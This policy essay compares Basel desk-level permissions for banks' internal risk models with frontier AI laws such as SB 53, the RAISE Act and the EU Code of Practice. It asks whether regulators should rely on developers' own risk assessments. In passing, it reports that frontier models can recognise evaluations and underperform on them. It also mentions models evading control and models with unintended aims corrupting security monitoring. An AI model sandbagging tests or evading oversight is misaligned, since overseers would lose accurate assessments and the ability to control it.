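# Partial and revocable regulatory reliance on AI developers' own risk assessments

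## What it means to rely on a firm's own risk assessment

Under regulatory reliance on self-assessment, a firm's own estimate of its risks determines what the firm must do. Bank supervisors adopted this approach in the 1990s for trading losses. More recently, legislators have also relied on self-assessment, though more loosely, in laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

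A firm knows its product's risks best because it built the product and holds the data, but it also gains from understating them, since a lower estimate usually means fewer precautions. A regulator can ignore the firm's estimate and apply one rule to every firm, but then it makes no use of what the firm knows. If it relies on the estimate instead, it needs a way to detect when the estimate is too low.

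A regulator can also accept a firm's risk estimate conditionally, by granting a self-assessment permission. This is an agreement that the firm's own assessment, within a stated scope, decides the firm's duties. A firm without the permission faces default obligations. The scope can be the whole firm or much narrower, such as one product or one kind of risk, and the regulator can withdraw all or part of the permission if the assessments prove unreliable.

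### How banks use their own risk models

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can lose so much money that it cannot repay its depositors and lenders. Supervisors therefore require a minimum amount of the bank's funding to come from its owners, who absorb losses first. This minimum is called required capital, and it is higher for riskier trading. Banks generally find owners' money more expensive than borrowed money, so they prefer a low requirement.

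One way to calculate the requirement is the standardised approach, a formula written by the regulator that puts a fixed charge on each type of holding. The other is an internal model, the bank's own statistical model of its risks, which the bank may use only with the supervisor's permission. Internal models have traditionally produced a value-at-risk figure, the loss that the model predicts the bank will exceed on only a stated share of days, often 1%. Supervisors backtest the model by comparing its past predictions with what then happened. A day on which the bank lost more than that day's value-at-risk counts as an exception.

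In an invented example, a bank's model gives a 1% value-at-risk of $10 million every day for a year. If the rule sets capital at three times value-at-risk, the bank needs $30 million. If the standardised formula gives $50 million for the same holdings, permission to use the model lowers the bank's capital requirement by $20 million. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions, which are days when the bank loses more than $10 million. This model produces twelve, or about one day in twenty instead of the predicted one in a hundred. If the days are independent, an accurate model would do that badly in roughly one year out of 100,000, so the supervisor can be fairly sure that this one is too optimistic. The supervisor can then demand extra capital, or withdraw the permission and send the bank back to the $50 million formula.

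Current international rules are more elaborate. They base capital on the average of the worst losses, keep value-at-risk for backtesting, and let supervisors grant or withdraw permission for a single trading desk. But they still depend on the same two conditions. Trading results arrive every day, so a bad model tends to show up within months, and supervisors can always fall back on the formula.

### What an AI developer's assessment contains

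A frontier developer instead has to assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, and how likely that is. California's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

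Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the steps of an assessment in their chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. To assess the risk from biological weapons, a developer might start with a threat model, which describes who could do the harm and how. One example is a person with some laboratory training who uses the AI to get past the stages that usually defeat amateurs. The developer would then test what the model can do with question sets and practical tasks, and run a human uplift study to compare how far people get with the model and without it. Next, it would test its safeguards, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs or access for vetted users only, by attacking them. Finally, it would draw a conclusion about the risk that remains.

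Under the Code, a developer may state that conclusion as a probability distribution, as a single word such as "moderate", or by rating a harm as unlikely but high in impact. The developer must add a safety margin, partly because testers can fail to bring out everything a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus, in which some emerging safety practices do not fit established risk management and may even undermine it. Two competent teams could probably read the same test results and reach different conclusions, and they would not have 250 outcomes a year to settle which team was right.

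A developer's risk assessment can determine whether it releases a model, because a developer that signs the Code commits to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The assessment also matters for internal use, because developers run new models inside the company first. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. They want developers to write a new risk report, a document arguing how large the remaining danger is, whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

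Security is less visible but can be expensive. Under the Code, the developer specifies which attackers its defences should withstand, taking account of what its models can do. It does not have to provide this protection for a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. A finding of low risk can therefore allow an earlier launch or a cheaper security programme, much as a low value-at-risk brings a smaller capital requirement.

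### Disclosure, checking and reliance

People who argue about AI regulation often run together three different things that a law can do with a developer's assessment.

Disclosure requires the developer to publish the assessment or send it to an agency. Outsiders can then criticise it, which may embarrass the developer into doing better, but the developer's legal duties do not depend on the assessment's conclusions.

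Checking means that someone outside the company examines its risk assessment. The examiner might rerun the capability tests and form an independent view of the danger, or might only confirm that the company followed its own written procedure. A company can pass the procedural check even if its assessment is badly wrong.

A regulator relies on a firm's risk assessment when the assessment's conclusion determines the firm's duties. In the banking example, the supervisor relies on the bank's model when the bank holds $30 million of capital instead of $50 million because the model produced a lower figure. This differs from disclosure, where the bank prints its value-at-risk in an annual report, and from checking, where the supervisor's staff inspect the model.

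A law can require disclosure and checking without relying on a company's risk assessment. It can also rely on an assessment that nobody outside the company has seen, although that would be reckless. The difference matters for revocation. A regulator can fine a company for failing to publish a report or for obstructing an auditor, but it has a permission to revoke only if it has agreed to treat the company differently because of its assessment.

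The common case in AI is less clear. A law may contain few fixed safety requirements and tell each developer to write its own rules and follow them. The developer's judgement then shapes its duties in practice, but because the legislature left most requirements open, not because a regulator gave permission for a stated scope.

### The law in December 2026

California was the first American state to act, and its SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in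 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois requirements for disclosure statements and whistleblower protection start on January 1, 2027, and those for safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In the EU, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to follow on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can follow the Code of Practice or show another way that they comply with the Act. Of the four regimes, then, only California's and the EU's bind developers in early December 2026.

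The state laws closely resemble each other. SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois details below come from the version the state Senate passed.

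| Regime | Who assesses | Who checks | If the assessment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer, against thresholds it sets | No compulsory outside audit; a state office receives summaries and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation for misleading statements, missing documents or breaches of the developer's own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, against thresholds it sets | No compulsory outside audit; a new state office receives summaries and can write further rules | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, on similar grounds |
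| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, against thresholds it sets | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, on similar grounds or for skipping the audit |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, against risk tiers it defines | The Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators also get access to some models | The Commission can demand information, model access or a recall, and can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

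None of these four regimes gives a developer permission to assess its own risks, whether for the whole company or for a single model, risk domain (one category of harm, such as cyberattack) or assessment method. The developer's judgement carries great weight in all four, but no regulator agreed to this subject to conditions.

Under the American laws, being wrong about a risk is not in itself an offence. If a developer reports that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons, and the model later does, California, New York and Illinois all exempt the statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. If serious harm follows, the developer must report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The attorney general can sue if the developer broke its own framework. Otherwise the developer continues to set its own thresholds,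 though it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

Illinois adds an audit, which checks procedure. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit as a move from documenting risk management to proving that it works as intended. The auditor sees unredacted material and cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. But the auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, so a developer that followed a threshold it had set far too high could still get a clean report.

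The European Code, by Samwald and colleagues, comes nearest to a partial permission. It requires each signatory to give outside evaluators free access to its models after release, but lifts that duty where a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to the same risk. The exemption covers one model and one risk at a time, and it rests on the developer's own comparison. The developer justifies that comparison in its report to the AI Office, but the Office does not have to agree beforehand, so it does not grant the exemption. Following the Code also does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act.

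Under the state laws, a regulator can revoke its acceptance of a federal rule in place of a state one, but that acceptance doesn't depend on a developer's assessment of its own risk. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts in and meets the federal rule then counts as complying with the state rule, until the developer withdraws or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke it if the federal rule is no longer equivalent.

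More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a growing consensus on published safety frameworks. But Congress could override such laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

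Adding a revocable permission to these state laws would be difficult because they provide so little to replace it if it is revoked. A bank that loses its permission must use a formula that the regulator wrote in advance. SB 53, by contrast, sets no test that every model must pass and no safeguard that every developer must install. If California wanted to stop relying on one company's assessments of biological risk, it would first have to decide what that company should do instead.

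## The case for granting permission in parts, as with bank trading desks

A firm can assess one risk well and another badly. A bank may have a good model of currency risk, built on years of daily prices for the major currencies, while its model of complicated share options leaves out much of what moves their value. If the supervisor has to approve or reject the bank's modelling as a whole, it must either accept the weak options model or reject the good currency model. With a separate permission for each activity, it can approve the currency model and reject the options model.

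A regulator can also withdraw a small permission more easily than a large one. This is probably the more important argument, because a permission that nobody dares to withdraw is unconditional in practice. Suppose a bank has ten trading desks, each of which needs $30 million of capital under its own model and $50 million under the regulator's formula. (Real totals are usually smaller than the sum, because one desk's losses often coincide with another's gains.) With every model approved, the bank needs $300 million. If the regulator withdraws permission for the whole bank, the requirement rises to $500 million, and the bank may have to raise money or sell assets quickly, quite possibly in a falling market. Withdrawing permission for one desk raises the requirement to $320 million, an increase of about 7%. Most banks could absorb that, so they have reason to believe the regulator would do it.

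Separate permissions also make the consequences of a mistake fall on the people who made it. GlobalCapital's *Breaking up the banks by the back door* points out that each desk submits its own models for approval and answers directly for the capital it uses. A desk head who gets a model wrong can't spread the damage across the bank.

### Why bank supervisors moved to trading desks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a forum of bank supervisors and central banks. It writes international standards, which national authorities turn into their own rules. Under the Committee's 1996 framework, supervisors granted or withdrew approval for internal models for a whole bank at once.

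In the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks lost more on trading than their capital requirements had allowed for. When a bank's own risk model performed poorly, supervisors struggled to move the bank quickly onto the standardised approach, according to the Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). The standardised formula used at the time took little account of what a bank held, so the switch could enormously raise the capital required of a bank that traded a lot.

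The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed approving models in smaller pieces and rewriting the formula so that it could serve as a credible fallback. The second consultation paper, published under the same title in 2013, warned more bluntly that differences between the two calculations could leave supervisors "without a credible option of removing model permission".

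The 2013 paper laid out an approval process in three steps. First, the supervisor judges the bank's organisation and its firm-wide model, and a bank that fails uses the formula for everything. Second, the bank nominates desks, each of which must pass its own tests. A desk that fails moves to the formula without affecting the others. Third, within an approved desk, the bank may model only those risk factors, such as a particular interest rate or share price, for which it has enough real market prices. For any other factor, it holds capital based on a stress scenario. Under the 2019 revision, a factor qualifies if it has 100 real prices in a year, and one with fewer can also qualify if it has at least four in every 90-day period.

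The Committee thus made the permission smaller and the fallback less painful at the same time. It also planned to have every bank calculate the formula's figure for each desk, even while the desk used a model, so that a supervisor would always have the replacement number ready. The Committee evidently thought that smaller permissions also needed a better formula behind them, so the reform is weaker evidence than it may look that smaller permissions are enough on their own.

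### What a desk has to show

The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk* defines a desk as a group of traders or trading accounts that follows a well-defined business strategy within a clear risk management structure. The bank draws the boundaries and the supervisor approves them. In the 2013 proposal, a desk also had a reporting line to senior management and its own budget and trading limits. The regulators mostly adopted units that banks already ran and kept records for.

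The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* contains the current tests. A bank supplies a year of results before the supervisor approves a model, and each desk must then keep passing on the most recent year of data. The tests use three versions of the same day's profit or loss:

- *Actual* profit and loss is what the desk really made or lost, including trades during the day but leaving out fees and commissions.
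- *Hypothetical* profit and loss is what the desk would have made if it had kept the previous evening's holdings unchanged. The bank revalues those holdings at today's market prices, using the same pricing models that produce its reported daily results.
- *Risk-theoretical* profit and loss is what the desk's risk model calculates for the day, using only the risks and valuation methods that the model contains.

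Suppose a desk starts the day holding one company's bonds. Rising interest rates cost the desk $600,000, and investors' growing worries about the company cost it another $400,000. The hypothetical loss is $1 million. If the risk model covers interest rates but leaves out worries about the company, the risk-theoretical loss is $600,000. If the traders sold some of the bonds at lunchtime, before the worst of the fall, the actual loss might be $700,000.

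### Counting exceptions

The first test is backtesting. The bank compares each day's value-at-risk with both the actual and the hypothetical loss, counts the exceptions for each separately, and uses the larger count. Hypothetical losses matter because quick traders can hide a bad model by selling early, as in the bond example. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out data.

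A desk must use the formula for all its holdings if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99th percentile, or more than 30 at the 97.5th, in the latest 12 months. If its model is accurate, losses should exceed these percentiles on 1% and 2.5% of days, which is an average of 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions over 250 trading days. Both limits are almost five times those averages.

These limits are generous. If days were independent, an accurate model would reach 13 exceptions at the 99th percentile in about two years out of a million. Bad days cluster in a crisis, so the real chance is higher. But the limits also let some poor models pass. If losses exceeded a model's value-at-risk on 3% of days, three times as often as they should, the model would break the 12-exception limit in only about one year in 25.

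### The attribution test

Backtesting depends on a handful of bad days, while the profit-and-loss attribution test uses all 250. For this test, the bank calculates two scores that compare the hypothetical result with the risk-theoretical one, to check whether the model leaves out important risks or values holdings too crudely.

For the Spearman correlation, the bank ranks the 250 days from worst to best by hypothetical result, ranks them again by risk-theoretical result, and calculates how closely the two sets of ranks agree:

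*Spearman = covariance of the two sets of ranks ÷ (standard deviation of the first × standard deviation of the second)*

A score of 1 means both results rank the days in the same order, and a score near 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score, the order of the days is irrelevant. Let *H(x)* be the share of days on which the hypothetical result was *x* dollars or lower, and *R(x)* the same share for the risk-theoretical result. Then:

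*Kolmogorov–Smirnov = the largest gap between H(x) and R(x) at any x*

Each day makes up 0.004 of the total, so a score of 0.12 means that, at some dollar amount, the two counts differ by 30 days.

A bank needs both scores because each catches errors that the other misses. A model that halves every gain and loss keeps the days in the same order, so its Spearman correlation is 1, but its Kolmogorov–Smirnov score is about 0.16 if daily results follow a bell curve. A model that produces the right mix of gains and losses on the wrong days has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov score near 0 but a low correlation.

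A desk is green if its correlation is above 0.80 and its Kolmogorov–Smirnov score is below 0.09. It is red if its correlation is below 0.70 or its Kolmogorov–Smirnov score is above 0.12, and it must then use the formula. Any other desk is amber and keeps its model but pays a surcharge.

If a bank's risk and trading systems collect prices at different hours, the bank may align the two for the comparison, provided it documents the change and justifies it to the supervisor. It may not adjust the hypothetical result to match the model.

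A desk that has lost its eligibility must stay on the formula until it is green on attribution and has kept within the exception limits for the past 12 months. Regaining permission is therefore harder than keeping it. For example, a desk with a correlation of 0.75 can keep its permission but couldn't regain it after losing it.

### Three invented desks

Suppose a bank runs these desks, with approved models on all three at the start of the year.

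| Desk | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov score | Exceptions at 99th / 97.5th percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 0.91 | 0.052 | 13 / 24 | Green on attribution, but must use the formula |
| Government bonds | 0.76 | 0.084 | 3 / 8 | Amber: keeps its model, with a surcharge |
| Share options | 0.95 | 0.140 | 0 / 0 | Red: must use the formula |

The currency desk's attribution scores show that its model includes the right risks, but the model underestimates how far exchange rates can move, perhaps because the bank fitted it to a calm year. The desk loses its eligibility at the thirteenth exception. It can return once it has had 12 or fewer exceptions in the past 12 months, if it is still green on attribution. Exceptions more than 12 months old no longer count, so after a few quiet months the desk might qualify again without having improved the model much.

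On the bond desk, one score is outside the green range. The model ranks too many days in the wrong order, maybe because it treats bonds of different maturities as if their prices always moved together. The bank has some time to fix this before the correlation falls below 0.70.

The share options desk loses its permission even though its capital may well be more than sufficient. Its model exaggerates every gain and loss by about 80%, so value-at-risk is far too high and the desk never has an exception. But it fails the attribution test, which counts overstated risk as an error as well as understated risk. If the bank brings the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score down to 0.10, the desk will be amber but still excluded, because it needs a score below 0.09 to regain permission.

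The bank's other desks can keep using their own models. Because faults may not stay within one desk, the Committee also requires the bank to pass a separate backtest of its combined trading, and at least 10% of the bank's capital requirement for trading risk must come from desks that qualify.

### The objection that sudden losses of permission put banks off

Losing one desk's permission may matter little to the bank as a whole but can still be disastrous for that desk. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body whose members include the large trading banks, pressed this point after the Committee published its new standard in January 2016. According to ISDA's *Market at Risk* (2016), a currency desk's requirement could rise by as much as 6.2 times on losing approval, and an equity desk's by 4.1 times. If every desk at the 21 banks in its sample failed, their total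 requirement for trading risk would be 2.4 times what they had been holding. ISDA feared that a desk that lost approval would suddenly have to shrink or close.

A desk may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its model. Banks told the trade publication Risk.net that approval depends more on the desk's trading strategy, according to *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB* (FRTB is the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book). Desks that hedge thoroughly, offsetting each risk with an opposite position, have less room for error than desks that leave their bets open.

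The arithmetic supports the complaint. Suppose a risk model's daily figure is typically wrong by $100,000, up or down at random. On a desk whose results usually swing by $1 million a day, the error barely affects the Spearman correlation, which stays above 0.99. On a well-hedged desk whose results usually swing by only $100,000, the same error lowers the correlation to about 0.69, which is in the red zone, so the desk loses its permission even though it is the safer of the two.

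Banks' plans changed as these problems became clear. In 2012 most banks using internal models expected to keep them for about as much of their trading as before. By July 2024 those that still planned to use models under the new rules expected them to cover only 15–40% of their trading books, compared with an average of 85% under the old rules, according to ISDA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2024), which draws on interviews at 26 banks. Many others planned to give up models for capital purposes altogether. Banks complained that they couldn't predict whether a desk would keep its approval.

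Delays caused some of the damage. The Committee moved its starting date from January 1, 2019 to January 1, 2022, and then to January 1, 2023, the date in Better Regulation's *MAR12 Definition of trading desk* (2020). National authorities followed their own timetables, which were also delayed and became less aligned. ISDA found that several banks that had started early lost momentum, moved money and staff to other projects, and concentrated on the formula while waiting for clearer rules.

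It is hard to judge how much of the retreat should count against desk-level permission. The interviews come from an industry that wanted looser rules, and the banks gave several other reasons. They disliked the high capital charges for risk factors with too few market prices and the cost of maintaining models. An overall minimum on capital also limited what some of them could save by modelling. Many thought the new formula was good enough and preferred it because it was simpler and more stable. That is close to what the Committee wanted, since it had set out to rely less on banks' models. If a fallback is good enough to make revocation credible, firms will also have less to gain from a permission.

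Still, the banks' complaint about unpredictability is serious for anyone designing a similar system. A firm has to pay for staff, data and testing before it knows whether it will keep the permission, and many will decide not to seek it.

### How the regulators replied

In the Basel Committee's 2013 proposal, a desk that failed any test moved to the formula immediately, and the 2016 standard kept an automatic switch for desks that failed attribution. The Committee's *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018) acknowledged that this could make a desk's requirement very volatile, and proposed the amber zone to make the move to the formula more gradual. It also replaced the attribution test. Banks were going to calculate scores from one month of data at a time and count the failures over a year, but the Committee worried that a month was too short to represent a model's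 performance, so the new scores use 12 months of data.

The Committee then narrowed the gap between model and formula in its final revision of January 2019, which cut the formula's charges for general interest rate risk by 30% and for currency risk by 50%. ISDA's figure of 6.2 times for a currency desk predates these cuts, so it probably overstates the jump under the final rules.

If severe market stress makes accurate models fail at several banks at once, supervisors may also let the affected desks keep using their models while the banks update them. The Committee reserves this option for the most extraordinary, system-wide circumstances.

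None of this fully satisfied the banks. In the ISDA interviews, five years after the final revision, they were still asking for the attribution test to become a monitoring tool with no automatic consequence. That would make capital requirements steadier, but it would also leave supervisors to decide case by case whether to withdraw a permission, which they had found very difficult before the reform. The banks also suggested capping a bank's total requirement for trading risk, across modelled and unmodelled desks, at the amount the formula alone would give. This would make permission more attractive without weakening the tests. But a bank would then have little to lose by trying models, and if good models showed that the formula's total was too low, the bank would not have to hold the extra capital.

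### Basel ideas in AI proposals

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six parts of the Basel system to AI models that developers use internally: capital buffers that grow with risk, stricter treatment of the most important institutions, buffers that rise in boom times, public disclosure, plans for winding a firm down, and technical expertise within the regulator. The six do not include desk-level permission, and nothing else in the proposal gives a developer a revocable right to rely on its own assessment.

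Mehta's equivalent of capital is a set of precautions, such as independent audits, slower deployment, isolation from networks and limits on the tools a model can use. How many precautions a model needs depends partly on a score that multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1. One factor represents how autonomously the model can act, and the other how many users and systems it could affect. A powerful model locked in a test environment would therefore need far fewer precautions than one with wide access, though a minimum value for the second factor keeps its score above zero.

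Part of this proposal could be the start of a revocable permission. Mehta expects developers to choose flattering values, as banks have done with their models, so a developer would disclose both its own score and one calculated from standard tables. A regulator would then have two figures for the same AI model, much as a bank supervisor has a model figure and a formula figure for the same desk. A revocable permission would also need a test for when the developer may use its own score, and conditions for regaining that right after losing it.

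The basic argument for partial permissions also applies to AI developers. A developer might carefully study whether its model helps people make biological weapons but have only a crude idea of whether the model could escape its control. A regulator could rely on the first assessment and apply default obligations for the second risk. This works less well if both assessments share a flaw. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognise some evaluations and underperform on them. If that happened during a developer's tests, its assessments could understate every kind of risk at once. So a regulator would want something like the bank-wide test alongside the narrower ones.

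Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banks. Nobody can audit an AI model's capabilities the way an accountant audits a balance sheet, no market continuously reprices a developer's risk, and capabilities change within weeks or months. There also could be no equivalent of a central bank that lends in an emergency after precautions have failed.

Attribution looks easier to adapt to AI than backtesting, the other desk test, because it doesn't depend on waiting for large losses. It compares a simplified model's estimate of a day's profit or loss with a fuller calculation for the same day. A regulator could similarly compare the developer's routine assessment with a longer and more expensive one of the same AI model, and withdraw permission in that risk domain if the two diverged too often. But a bank's fuller calculation starts from market prices, which are largely outside the bank's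 control, while the longer AI assessment would depend on another set of experts to choose what to test and interpret the results.

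## The case for trusting the whole company and requiring disclosure

A regulator that grants permissions one risk at a time has to know what a good assessment of each risk looks like, and what a developer should do instead if its own assessment fails. Supporters of California's SB 53 doubt that anyone knows this yet. They would let each developer manage all its risks in its own way for now, require it to publish how it does so, and use the results to write better rules later.

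### Gathering evidence before writing detailed rules

California took this course after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from an "evidence dilemma", a phrase from an international scientific report on AI safety. Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but if legislators wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them no time to act.

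The group proposes starting with rules that mainly produce evidence. Developers know the most about what their models can do, so the state should draw on that knowledge while making sure that others can check it, an approach the group calls "trust but verify". Much of the information already exists inside the companies, so publishing it should cost them little. American free-speech law is another reason to keep the demands modest, because courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosure of plain facts than of highly subjective opinions. An overall judgement about catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion than a count of incidents is.

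When disclosure is voluntary, developers leave a lot out. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 47% on risks, 31% on what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% on the effects of their models in use.

Tests before release can't show everything that will go wrong afterwards, so the group also recommended incident reports, which governments already collect on aircraft, vaccines and cyberattacks. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of reported incidents every year from January 1, 2027. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must start advising every year on whether the law still covers the right models and companies.

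The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also supports this approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defended it as a critical first step in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, and one of the three experts who led that report contributed to the Carnegie one. The Carnegie report is therefore better read as an update from some of the same people than as an independent assessment.

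The history in the 2025 report supports checking companies' claims at least as strongly as it supports trusting them. In 1954 American tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt about the dangers of smoking, while research they funded privately confirmed those dangers. ExxonMobil publicly called projections of global warming speculative, even though its own researchers modelled it fairly accurately. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they conclude that transparency is not enough and that someone independent has to check what companies claim.

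SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but the final one does not. A committee analysis for the California Legislature called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Late amendments also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Singer and colleagues give unauthorised access to outside databases as an example of a risk that has become real. But a developer would probably not have to report a model breaking into a database if the model injured no one, did not deceive the developer, and caused less than $1 billion in damage.

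### Risks that belong to the company

Another argument for treating the company as a whole is that dividing reliance misses much of the danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want frontier AI law to apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This would spare start-ups, but Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies.

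Some of the risks they describe do not come from any particular model. A developer might guard an unpublished training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body responsible for preventing such failures. A regulator could approve the biological tests for every one of the developer's models and still miss these problems.

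Other risks appear only when models are used together. Suppose a developer's best model can carry out long projects on its own but has no dangerous biological knowledge, while a weaker model has the knowledge but can't plan. Each might pass its own assessment, yet someone using both could get help that neither gives alone. Faults in one model can also spread. A model with aims its developer did not intend might help to build the next model, or monitor the company's security, and then the developer could no longer rely on the new model or the monitoring.

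Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time. But bank supervisors first judge the bank's organisation as a whole and then grant permissions desk by desk, and an AI regulator could do the same. Their examples are therefore a good reason for a company-wide test, but a weaker reason to do without narrower permissions.

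A law that attaches duties to each new model also has to define what counts as a new model, which is hard because developers keep retraining, combining and extending their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that each developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and again whenever it makes a decision likely to add substantial capability or risk.

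They also warn that if finding a dangerous property brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look. Their warning is about which models a law should cover, but it applies equally to a self-assessment permission, because a developer would have lighter duties as long as it found nothing alarming. Disclosure laws weaken this incentive but don't remove it, because a developer that finds a danger under SB 53, for example, still has to take whatever precautions its own framework prescribes.

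None of this shows that regulators should trust the company. Entity-based regulation, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, could range from making companies publish information to imposing the operating licences and continuous inspections that nuclear power stations face. If a bad safety culture can spoil every assessment a company makes, a regulator that trusts all of them may be misled by all of them at once.

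### What happens after a bad assessment

If a developer lies about a catastrophic risk, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

If the assessment is careless or mistaken, supporters count on other people to notice. Outside researchers can compare the published summary with what the model does, and employees who work on catastrophic risk have legal protection if they report a serious danger. Bommasani and colleagues expect competition to help, since a company with visibly worse practices than its rivals would attract scrutiny. Outside scrutiny works better for released models than for models used only internally, because developers send summaries of their internal-use assessments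 to the state in confidence.

The ban on false statements may also give critics less to examine. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, feared that companies would find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews or blog posts. Companies must still discuss that risk in the reports the law requires, but they could keep those reports vague.

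SB 53 starts from the developer's own judgement, so California grants no permission that it could later withdraw. This design follows from its supporters' view of the evidence. To write default obligations for a company that had lost the state's trust, legislators would need the knowledge they hope the law will produce. They could replace SB 53 with a stricter law, and Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute argues that California's disclosure laws should be a starting point rather than a limit. But a stricter law would apply to careful and careless developers alike.

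Regulation might also come late. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the first American regulation, a one-line warning on cigarette packets, followed in 1966. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, nine years before the federal government required seat belts in new cars. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that society has only a fraction of that time to settle its rules for AI. California has moved much faster, but more than two years will have passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the first annual summary of incidents.

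### The White House's Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities takes a similar approach without a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. President Trump published it on September 29 as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

In an agreement with the White House, major AI developers promise to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also promise outside audits and an independent board-level committee to review internal reports on these controls (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump, who still opposes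 federal legislation, called the agreement "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

The commitment is more demanding than SB 53 in one respect, because it includes an audit and California requires none. A company that skips the audit breaks its promise but doesn't, in itself, break the law. If the company copied the promise into its published safety framework, California could enforce it, which the White House can't, because SB 53 makes large developers comply with their own frameworks.

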